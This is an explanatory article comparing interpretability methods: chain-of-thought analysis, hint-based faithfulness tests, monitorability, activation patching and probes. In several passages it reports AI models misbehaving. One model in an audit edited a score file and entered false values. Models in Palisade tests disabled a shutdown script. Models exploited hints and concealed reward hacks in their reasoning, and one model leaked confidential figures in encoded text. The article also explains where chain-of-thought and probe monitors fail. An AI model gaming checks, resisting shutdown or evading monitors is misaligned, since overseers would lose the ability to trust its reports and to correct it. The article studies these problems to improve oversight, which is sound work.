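# Why no single method reliably explains an AI system: chain-of-thought analysis, probes, sparse autoencoders and transcoders compared

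## What does it mean to interpret an AI system?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a model produced a particular output. Anyone who runs a language model (a neural network that continues text, like the ones behind chatbots) can read every number it computes. The difficulty is working out what those numbers mean, because nobody chose them by hand. Training adjusted billions of settings automatically until the model predicted text well, without labeling what any of them does.

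Researchers have four main ways to interpret a language model. They can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. They can train a probe, a small classifier that detects one chosen property in the model's internal numbers. They can use a sparse autoencoder to break those numbers into a large set of learned features, each meant to stand for one concept. Or they can trace a computation with transcoders, which are simplified stand-ins for parts of the model. The methods suit different questions, and no one has shown any of them to be reliable on its own.

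### From text to the next token

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table, called the embedding, and replaces it with a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, which every layer of the network reads from and adds to. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. That model computes 32 successive versions of the vector, or about 131,000 numbers, for every token. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation.

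Each layer does two jobs, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out step by step. The first is attention. A set of "attention heads" works in parallel, and each head assigns weights to the current token and the earlier ones, gathers information from the heavily weighted tokens, and adds it to the current token's vector. This is the only point at which information moves between tokens. The second job belongs to the MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function g, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The numbers in the middle are what researchers usually mean by neurons. Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer turns a vector x into x″ like this:

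x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′), where MLP(x′) = g(x′ · W_in) · W_out

After the last layer, one more matrix (the unembedding) converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The model writes a chain of thought in this same loop, so each token of it becomes input for the next round.

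Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a good model continues with "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, so either something inside the model's layers represents "spider", or the model has memorised a phrase about webs and legs. The output would be the same in both cases, and interpretability is the attempt to find out which process produced it.

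The additions in the formula help a little, because a researcher can separate the contributions that components add to the stream. But sharing one stream also makes it crowded. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

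### Why one neuron is not one concept

Trying to understand a network one neuron at a time, by finding the neuron for cats and then the one for dishonesty, mostly fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reported in *Toy Models of Superposition* that some neurons in the networks they had studied match a clean concept, but that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey of the field, that attention heads and whole layers are no better than neurons as natural units.

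The leading explanation is superposition: a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, offer a case small enough to check by hand. Suppose a network has two numbers in which to store three colours. It can point them at the corners of an equilateral triangle:

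- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue: (−1/2, −√3/2)

We store a mixture by multiplying each direction by the amount of that colour and adding the results. Red raises the first number by 1, while green and blue each lower it by a half. A researcher who watched only that "neuron" would see it react to all three colours and would struggle to say what it is for.

The three directions sum to zero, so adding equal amounts of red, green and blue to a mixture leaves the stored numbers unchanged. Dark red (one third red, nothing else) and salmon (full red plus two thirds each of green and blue) are both stored as (1/3, 0), so they can't be told apart. Sparsity removes this ambiguity. If no more than two colours ever occur together, salmon can't occur, and every point stands for exactly one mixture.

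Reading a mixture back still distorts it somewhat. Storing red and green at full strength gives the point (1/2, √3/2). Measuring how far that point lies along each colour's direction gives readings of 1/2 for red, 1/2 for green and −1 for blue. Many networks set negative readings to zero, which leaves the right two colours, but at half strength. Researchers call this kind of distortion interference.

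Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, spread out as a pentagon. Large models have room for far more features. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n.

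It is less clear how far the toy results apply to real models, as noted in the 2022 paper, and later work has found concepts with a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Still, anyone looking for concepts has to look for directions that involve many neurons, and no one has a list of those directions.

### What an explanation can claim

Suppose a researcher reports that a model "represents spider" while it answers the question about legs. At its weakest, this could mean *presence*, that someone who examined the activations could detect the concept. A claim of *use* adds that the answer depends on the concept. A claim of *mechanism* gives the route to the answer, say from the web to "spider" and from "spider" to "eight". A claim of *completeness* adds that the route leaves out nothing important, such as a memorised phrase that contributed equally to the answer in parallel.

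People easily mistake evidence for one claim about a model for evidence of another. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) summarizes the distinctions as "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". Information can be present in a model without anyone having traced an effect to it. An effect can be traced to a component that matters for producing fluent text in general. Disturbing a point in the network can change the output regardless of what that point encodes.

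*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model refusing a harmful request. If a layer's activations predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not compute it, since some earlier concept might drive both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that shows an effect under the tested conditions. It doesn't yet identify *the* refusal mechanism, and the effect may not hold for new jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a refusal). One can also ask what change would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak that worked, though the answer is specific to that run.

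A probe is used to test for presence, and only of a concept its maker chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder is also used to detect presence, but of many concepts that nobody specified beforehand, and how well it reconstructs the original activation gives a rough measure of completeness. Joshi and colleagues note that even a good reconstruction doesn't show that its features are the one correct set. Transcoders are used to study mechanism, meaning which features fed into which others to produce an answer, and whatever they fail to reproduce is a visible gap in completeness. A chain of thought also reads like an account of mechanism, but reading it doesn't involve examining the computation, so whether it matches what happened inside the model has to be checked separately.

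Many researchers once hoped that one technique would cover everything. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they had given up on a "One True Technique" by 2026.

### Changing an activation and watching the output

None of the four methods can show that a model uses the information the method finds without a further experiment. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a simple experiment of this kind. Researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude to pick a sport silently and then name it. Just before Claude answered, they inspected its activations with a tool that assigns a direction to each word in the vocabulary. "Soccer" ranked highest, and Claude then answered "soccer". This was only a correlation, because the pattern could have tracked the answer without affecting it. So the researchers removed the "Soccer" pattern and inserted an equally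 strong "Rugby" pattern, and Claude answered "rugby".

They did the same with the spider question, where replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. This is good evidence that the model uses the animal as an intermediate step and isn't just repeating a phrase. The technical paper behind these experiments, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, explains that the researchers measure how strongly the activation points along each word's direction, swap the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation alone.

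One swap only partly worked. While Claude read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, Claude answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The edit changed the first two answers but had no visible effect on the continuation, even though all three tasks depend on the language of the passage. A claim that the model uses a pattern is therefore always a claim about a particular task.

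Researchers run this kind of test in several ways. Ablation removes something, for instance by setting a neuron's value to zero or subtracting a direction. Steering adds or subtracts a direction to see how behaviour changes. Patching copies an activation from one run into another. For example, a researcher might save an activation while the model processes a question about the capital of Italy, insert it at the same place during a question about the capital of France, and check whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome.

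*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying an activation from a working run into a broken one tests whether that activation is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while copying from the broken run into the working one tests whether it is *necessary*. The two tests can disagree, and *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that in general neither result limits the other. They usually disagree because of redundancy. If several components each carry enough information to determine the answer, patching any one of them flips the output, but removing any one changes nothing because the others still supply that information. A researcher who ran only the removal test would wrongly rule out an important component.

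A large effect can mislead as well. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that named a wrong option, then tested whether the models drew on the hint when they explained their answers afterwards. In the strongest case, the hint could be recovered almost perfectly from a direction in the activations, and editing along that direction had a clearly bigger effect than editing along a random direction of matched geometry. Most papers would probably have stopped there. Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction by the same procedure but scrambled the hint labels, so the direction could carry no information about which hint was which. Editing along it reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of the apparent influence had nothing to do with the hint's content. Whether the models used the hint is therefore not established, since failing this test doesn't show that they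 ignored it, and the hint may have influenced them by a route the experiment didn't test.

### What the explanations are for

Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring, auditing, debugging, prediction and science among the goals of interpretability, and these require very different depths of understanding.

Live monitoring requires the least understanding of the model. A monitor has to detect harmful content quickly and with little compute, and its operator may not care how the model computes anything. The monitor must also raise few false alarms. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that flags 5% of the harmless ones raises about 500 false alarms for every real case. For this reason, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) gave false alarms on ordinary traffic the most weight when they set the thresholds in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their work at Google DeepMind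 informed the probes now used to detect misuse of Gemini, Google's main model.

Auditing before release reverses the priorities. Auditors have one model and some time to follow up each lead, so a false lead wastes only a few hours, while missing a hidden tendency is much worse. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the model edited the file that held a system's score instead of improving the system's performance. "Manipulation" showed up in the model's activations as it typed the false values, and the auditors needed only its presence to know where to look.

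Debugging requires a cause that an engineer can change. Engineers tend to discover that an explanation is wrong when the fix based on it doesn't work. Astral Codex Ten recounts how Anthropic found features for "security risk" and "unsafe code pattern" active while its model Mythos took overly aggressive actions on a computer. Suppressing them made the model *more* aggressive, apparently because they had been helping to restrain it.

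Investigating an incident is harder. Suppose a coding agent has deleted a customer's database and an investigator wants to know why. A method that is right on average may be wrong about this particular run, and there may be no fix to test that would reveal the mistake. The main danger is a plausible but false explanation, because people will assign blame and rewrite safeguards based on it.

Scientists can accept slow, partial results and mistakes that others correct later. They can start with tiny models, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues did with networks of two layers or fewer. But they want to understand a model's mechanisms, and they want findings that hold beyond the prompts they tested, so evidence that would satisfy the operator of a monitor resolves very few of their questions.

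### When a method counts as reliable

All of these users need to know how often a method goes wrong on the cases that matter to them, including cases unlike those its makers trained and tested it on. A method is "reliable" here if that error rate is known. A low rate is welcome, but the basic requirement is knowing the rate, so that users can plan around the errors.

Monitoring comes closest to being reliable. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on one large model's activations. They reported that it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in test conversations, with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless conversations. A claim of reliability should state both kinds of error and describe the test material, as this one does. The result holds for that model and that kind of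 conversation, and whether it transfers to other systems is still unknown.

Such figures tend not to hold up on unfamiliar inputs. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, a shift that any popular product will face from launch. New probe designs helped with long prompts but did little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor and search for inputs its makers didn't cover.

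Measuring an error rate also requires an answer key. Alfano and colleagues had a rough one, because a language model had labelled each passage as harmful or harmless under a written policy. Claims about how a model arrived at an answer usually have no answer key, because nobody knows independently what the model computed.

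## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A model's written reasoning often shows part of how it reached its answer, but a reader can't tell from the text alone what is missing. Developers train most of today's leading models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The resulting chain of thought, or trace, is unusually convenient evidence because it is in ordinary language and in order, and anyone with access can read it without special tools.

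A trace can relate to the answer in two ways. Some problems are too long for a model to solve without writing. A model that multiplies two six-digit numbers, for example, usually has to write down the partial products and use them as working memory. On an easier problem, the model may have nearly settled on an answer before it starts writing, so the trace justifies a choice already made. Emmons and colleagues (2025) called the first case "CoT-as-computation" and the second "CoT-as-rationalization" (CoT is short for chain of thought). *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists this distinction among the precursors of its own.

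The reasoning a model writes before answering looks much like an explanation it gives afterward. Training mostly rewards a correct final answer, so it doesn't force either to be accurate, and a model isn't penalized for skipping or inventing a step if the answer is right. For instance, when researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added two numbers, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, although its internal computation worked differently.

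### Reading the trace and tampering with it

The simplest way to study a model's written reasoning, or trace, is to read it. People can read a handful of traces, but for millions, developers use an automated monitor. This is a second language model that receives each trace along with a question, such as whether an agent is trying to cheat on its tests. Some providers release only a summary of the raw trace, which limits what a reader can learn. Li and colleagues point out that a summary can omit the hedging and backtracking that would have shown how unsure the model was. It can also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

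Reading a model's reasoning can't establish that its answer depended on that reasoning. To test this, researchers edit the reasoning and let the model continue from the edited version. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 (reviewed in Young 2026, *Lie to Me*). They cut the reasoning off early and made the model answer. If a model gives the same answer after reading only a third of its reasoning, the rest probably didn't affect the answer. They also inserted mistakes, much as one might change 5 × 12 = 60 to 5 × 12 = 50, and checked whether the error carried through to the answer. Finally, they paraphrased the reasoning. If rewording it changed the answer, the model might have been using something in the exact phrasing that human readers don't see.

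A later variant tests single sentences. The researcher cuts the trace just before a sentence, has the model continue from there, say 100 times, and compares the answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. If 90 continuations reach option B with the sentence and only 40 without it, the sentence strongly affects the answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan et al., 2025) used this kind of resampling and found that the most influential sentences tend to be plans and second thoughts rather than calculations.

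Lanham and colleagues found that answers depended on the written reasoning much more on some tasks than on others, so there is no single figure for how much a given model relies on it.

Even when an answer depends strongly on the trace, the trace may omit what shaped the reasoning. For example, a model might read a professor's endorsement of option C, write a slanted argument for C without mentioning the professor, and then answer C because of the argument. Every edit to the trace would confirm that the answer depends on it, but the trace would still omit why the argument favored C. Weak dependence is also ambiguous, because the model may have corrected an inserted mistake without saying so, or several sentences may be redundant, just as components inside a model can be.

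### Planting a hint

Nobody has a complete account of a model's computation to check its written reasoning against, but researchers can plant a known influence on the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 by adding biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an answer attributed to an authority. The features swayed the models' answers, but the written explanations didn't mention them.

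An example with invented numbers shows how researchers score such an experiment. A researcher asks a model 200 multiple-choice questions, then asks them again with a hint that points to a wrong option. On 40 questions, the model switches to the hinted answer. The researcher reads those 40 traces and finds that 12 give the hint as a reason, so the faithfulness score is 12/40, or 30%. The other 160 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect for the trace to mention.

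A few of the 40 switches may have nothing to do with the hint, since almost any change to a prompt changes some answers. The researcher can estimate how many by counting switches to the options the hint didn't point to. With four options, there are two of these besides the model's original answer. If the model switched to them 6 times in total, an average of 3 each, then about 3 of the 40 switches to the hinted option were probably unrelated to the hint too. If none of those 3 traces mentioned the hint, the corrected score is 12/37, or 32%.

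This score measures whether the trace mentions one cause that the researcher chose. A model could mention every hint and still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning. A low score doesn't make the rest of the text false either, since the 28 traces that don't mention the hint might still contain calculations the model actually did.

The best-known results come from Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young recounts, Chen and colleagues planted six types of hint in questions from two standard tests. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint were generally longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers made mentions modestly more frequent, then stopped helping. When training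 taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time, which is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes to catch cheating by reading the traces.

### How much the score depends on the hint and the judge

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), the largest nearly a hundred times the size of the smallest. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. One hint, which only moved the wrong option to position A, rarely changed an answer, and Young left it out of the comparison between hints. The other five produced 10,276 switches, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged 69.7% of the reasoning traces for those switches to be faithful. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model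 size explained almost none of the difference.

Young also scored the same traces with another method, which searched them for keywords and then passed the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The table gives the share of traces that each method counted as faithful.

| What the hint told the model | Switches | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
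| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata list this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The type of hint mattered almost as much as the choice of model. By Claude's count, the models acknowledged the hint most often when it was a stolen answer key and least often when it was their own supposed earlier answer. Cornish and Rogers, whom Young cites, found a larger gap on logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model's overall acknowledgment rate therefore depends heavily on which hints the researcher used.

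The measured rate of faithfulness also depends on the judge. For the professor hint, almost every trace counted as faithful by keywords and panel, but barely half did by Claude's count. This is probably because the keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. A trace that mentions the professor's opinion, includes a promise to check it independently, and then gives an argument for the professor's answer would pass the keyword search but might well fail with Claude. The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the twelve by keywords and panel, with 98.9%, but seventh by Claude's count, with 68.3%. Young compared the judges only with each other, not with human labels, so the error rate of either is unknown.

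DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 39% of the time in Anthropic's study and 74.8% of the time in Young's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment account for the gap. That seems plausible, but it means the two numbers don't measure the same thing. Both studies still found that models regularly leave out a cause that changed their answer, as R1 did in about a quarter of cases even in Young's study.

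For people who see only the final answer, the explanation it gives is a poor substitute for the reasoning trace. A rough keyword count found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers that followed them. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but it could also arise because answers are shorter and nobody asked the models to disclose their influences.

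All of these experiments use artificial hints, and a model might behave differently without them. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. They asked models to make the same comparison in both directions, for example whether one river is longer than another and then whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the repeated pattern suggests that a bias towards one answer came before the reasoning. This was much rarer in the strongest reasoning models of the time than in weaker ones. The method detects only contradictory answers, so it can't measure how often reasoning is unfaithful overall.

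### Why an incomplete trace can still give a model away

Many safety researchers accept all this and still want to read traces. They argue that a monitor doesn't need a full explanation of what caused the behavior. Suppose a coding agent writes that the tests are hard to pass and that it will make the test function always return "true". The trace omits the deeper cause, perhaps a training process that rewarded passing tests by any means, but anyone who reads it can still see that the agent is cheating.

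Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) write in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitoring a model's chain of thought for an intent to misbehave is imperfect and misses some misbehaviour, like every other known method of oversight. They recommend investing in it alongside other methods. They also warn that the opportunity to monitor reasoning this way may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

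Li and colleagues define two separate properties, faithfulness and monitorability. A step in a trace is *faithful* when its content reflects the computation that produced the output. This requires the model's activations to encode that content, and the encoded content to contribute causally to the answer. A behaviour is *monitorable*, for a given kind of monitor, when the monitor detects it on new cases more accurately than a simple baseline does. Unlike faithfulness, monitorability depends on the monitor, so a better monitor can improve it even when the trace is unchanged.

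Researchers disagree about how closely faithfulness and monitorability are linked. Korbak and colleagues treat tests of faithfulness as proxies for monitorability. Emmons and colleagues argue that monitorability is the property that matters for live monitoring. Li and colleagues argue that each property requires separate evidence, and support this with two experiments.

In one study, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-14B and two larger models examine computer code for security flaws. To look for signs that DeepSeek-14B's written analysis was connected to its internals, they removed a direction in its activations that was associated with identifying a flaw. Its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions. This is modest evidence that the direction has some causal role, and they don't present it as proof of faithfulness. They then gave a jury of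 three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer, and asked it to label each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury was right 42% of the time on DeepSeek-14B's analyses, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%.

The jury was too lenient, marking only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses across the three models as incorrect. In one analysis, DeepSeek-14B wrote that null characters inside a piece of text would cause a buffer overflow, because the function that measures the text would stop early and the program would reserve too little memory. This was wrong because the functions that copy the text stop at the same character, so nothing overflows. The jury unanimously accepted the argument, but two human reviewers rejected it. Under a stricter rubric, the jury marked almost nothing as correct. Two people with the same materials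 agreed with each other far more than the jury agreed with either of them.

The other experiment had the opposite result. A hint that an expert endorsed a wrong option changed many of DeepSeek-14B's answers, and a monitor correctly classified all 22 cases as changed or unchanged. Most of the traces mentioned the expert. But all seven attempts to find a part of the model that controlled the effect failed, so nobody could check whether the mentions matched how the hint affected the model internally.

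These experiments support the definitions but don't settle the practical argument. In the expert study, the monitor could have done equally well by looking only at the final answer, as Li and colleagues point out, so its perfect score doesn't show that the trace was useful. The security study tests whether a jury can spot a technical mistake, which depends on expertise. Korbak and colleagues are mainly concerned with intent, and a jury that misses a subtle error about memory might still notice an agent that writes about disabling its tests. Stronger monitors may also close the gap, as Li and colleagues concede. The security study does establish that a monitor's failure isn't evidence that a trace is unfaithful. A developer who assumed it was might spend months trying to improve the traces when the monitor was at fault.

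### A case where reading was enough to find the cause

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that in some runs, some models disabled a script that would have shut down the computer. The models were working through a series of maths problems when they received a message that the shutdown would happen before they finished. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation.

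Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown. They first read its reasoning traces, which focused on completing the assigned problems and treated the shutdown as an obstacle. This suggested that the model simply had two conflicting instructions and had prioritised the wrong one. When they rewrote the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared.

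The conclusion holds even if the traces are unfaithful, because researchers used them to form a hypothesis and then tested it with a new prompt. If Gemini had been talking about maths problems to hide a wish to survive, clearer instructions about priorities should have left at least some of the resistance in place. Researchers could do this quickly and without access to activations. The result settles the question for this setup, but it doesn't show what the same model would do in other situations, particularly ones where its instructions are already clear.

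### Traces are becoming less informative

How well monitoring works also varies by model. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests in which one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first did. In some tests, the monitor judges whether a planted hint influenced the answer. In others, it identifies which steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether the model cheated on a coding task. They found that monitors that could read the chain of thought outperformed those that saw only actions, and that longer traces were typically easier to monitor. Frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

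OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies these tests to a model that the company released in September 2026. The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases that a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears, which makes it hard to score well by flagging too many cases. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

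Astra's reasoning traces were harder to monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most trace lengths. Monitors with access to everything, including actions, also did worse with Astra in most comparisons. OpenAI attributes the drop mainly to shorter traces that omit or weaken the evidence, including more that are empty or nearly empty. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote long traces.

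Longer reasoning didn't close this gap everywhere. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning trace gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. The hint experiments found the same omission in models from 2023 onwards.

Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but this is only partly good news. On the health questions, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. In a test that involved leaking confidential figures, both models leaked them, but Astra was easier to catch because it usually hid them in conspicuous blocks of encoded text, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

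Astra's traces may be shorter partly because it relies on them less. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a maths problem Astra could solve without writing any reasoning. It expressed the result as a time horizon, which is how long a person would take on problems that the model gets right half the time. OpenAI reports a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautions that Astra's estimate may be somewhat inflated if some of the problems were in its training data.

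The best argument for monitoring a model's written reasoning is that some plans are too complicated to carry out without writing them down. As models get better at reasoning without writing, monitors can see the reasoning behind fewer tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the argument still holds for tasks that are hard enough, but Astra can now do a much larger range of tasks without writing out its reasoning. AISI also found that Astra's style was more compressed than its predecessors', with more phrases whose meaning was unclear.

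Developers can make a model's written reasoning less reliable by penalising the model when a monitor finds signs of misbehaviour in it. The model can learn to leave those signs out while continuing to misbehave.

### Uses and costs

The strongest use of written reasoning is live monitoring, especially for misconduct that takes some planning, and it works best when the monitor also sees the model's actions. A suspicious trace is a good reason to look closer, but a clean trace is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, particularly if it is short. Auditors and engineers can also use traces to form hypotheses, as in the shutdown case, provided they then change something and check whether the behaviour changes too. For someone investigating a single incident, a trace documents what the model wrote before it acted but doesn't establish why it acted.

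Li and colleagues apply this to a university that wants to audit a tutoring assistant for undue deference to authority. Based on their expert study, the university could use a monitor to flag answers swayed by a false appeal to authority, in cases like those they tested, but it could not show students the trace as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

Reading reasoning traces is cheap for an interpretability method. Young paid $48.99 to have Claude Sonnet 4 judge 10,276 traces, about half a cent each. Interventions take more compute because each one means running the model again. For example, explaining one answer by resampling every sentence of a 50-sentence trace 100 times takes 5,000 new continuations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a "significant compute cost" for monitoring every use of Astra that involves tools, but gives no figure.

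The other requirement is access to the reasoning. A developer can read its own model's raw traces, but outsiders often have to rely on summaries, and they don't always get those. AISI found that in long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing from the service that outside users connect to.

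## What does a probe prove when it finds a concept inside a model?

A successful probe proves that a model's activations carry information about a concept, at least on data like the examples the probe was trained on, but not that the model uses that information. Developers still want probes, partly because a probe doesn't need written reasoning and so may detect plans that a model leaves out of its chain of thought.

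### How a probe turns an activation into a score

To build a probe, a researcher collects examples with a concept and examples without it, such as deceptive and honest answers, runs them all through the model, and saves the activations from one layer. The standard design is the linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant b:

score = w · h + b

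The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), then converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of 2 becomes about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b, but not the model itself, until the results are near 1 for examples with the concept and near 0 for the rest. The user then picks a threshold above which the probe flags the concept.

A simpler version skips the training. The researcher averages the activations with the concept, averages those without it, and subtracts. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the method:

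- average with the concept: (0.8, 0.1, 0.4)
- average without it: (0.2, 0.1, 0.0)
- difference, used as w: (0.6, 0, 0.4)

A new activation of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. The two averages score 0.64 and 0.12, so the threshold halfway between them is 0.38. This difference-of-means probe flags the new activation because its score is above the threshold.

The middle number does not affect the probe's score, because it was the same in both averages. In the new activation it is 0.5, far from the 0.1 of either group, which might mean that the input is unlike anything the researcher collected. The score would be the same if the number were 0.1. A probe has no built-in way to flag unfamiliar inputs, which causes several of the failures described below.

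### Present but perhaps unused

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to find out what information could be read from each layer of a network. The worry was that a probe might learn a concept itself instead of finding it in the model. For example, a probe that sorts words into nouns and verbs might identify each word and memorise that "table" is a noun, even if the model doesn't represent parts of speech.

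*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) summarises a check that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't represent these labels, so any success on this "control task" comes from the probe memorising them. If a probe scores 97% on real grammar and 92% on the random labels (invented figures), the 97% is weak evidence that the activations encode grammar, but if it scores only 60% on the random labels, they probably do encode something about it.

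A probe can pass a control task even if the model doesn't use the information the probe found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that an activation can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later layer reads. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from trials in which a model had to output one of about 50 possible values and chose the wrong one. A linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right value 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

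Researchers can test a probe's finding by intervening on the model. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues did this with "amnesic probing", which removes the direction a probe has found and measures how much worse the model then performs its task. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the removal reduced performance.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features a probe relies on also affect the model's answers. Their probe predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model that they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12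 of the top 100 features appeared in both rankings. Removing shared features flipped the model's answer on up to 27% of statements, while removing an equal number that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

So the model uses part of what the probe reads, and much of the rest mainly affects the probe's output. The gap was narrower when the features were ranked on half the data and a smaller set was tested on the other half, where the first two figures were 12.2% and 8.5%. The flips also went mostly one way. In one test, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed from "False" to "True", with no gain in accuracy. This is good evidence that the features affect the answer, but weaker evidence that they represent the model's view of what is true.

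Steering can also work well where a probe barely detects the concept. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) studied a Llama model with 70 billion parameters in scenarios that gave it an incentive to deceive but no instruction to. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered, a probe could barely tell upcoming deception from honesty (53% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%). Yet directions taken from that token worked best for steering. Subtracting one of them turned 86% of fabricated answers honest, against an average of 35% for random directions. Probe accuracy would therefore have been a poor guide to where to intervene.

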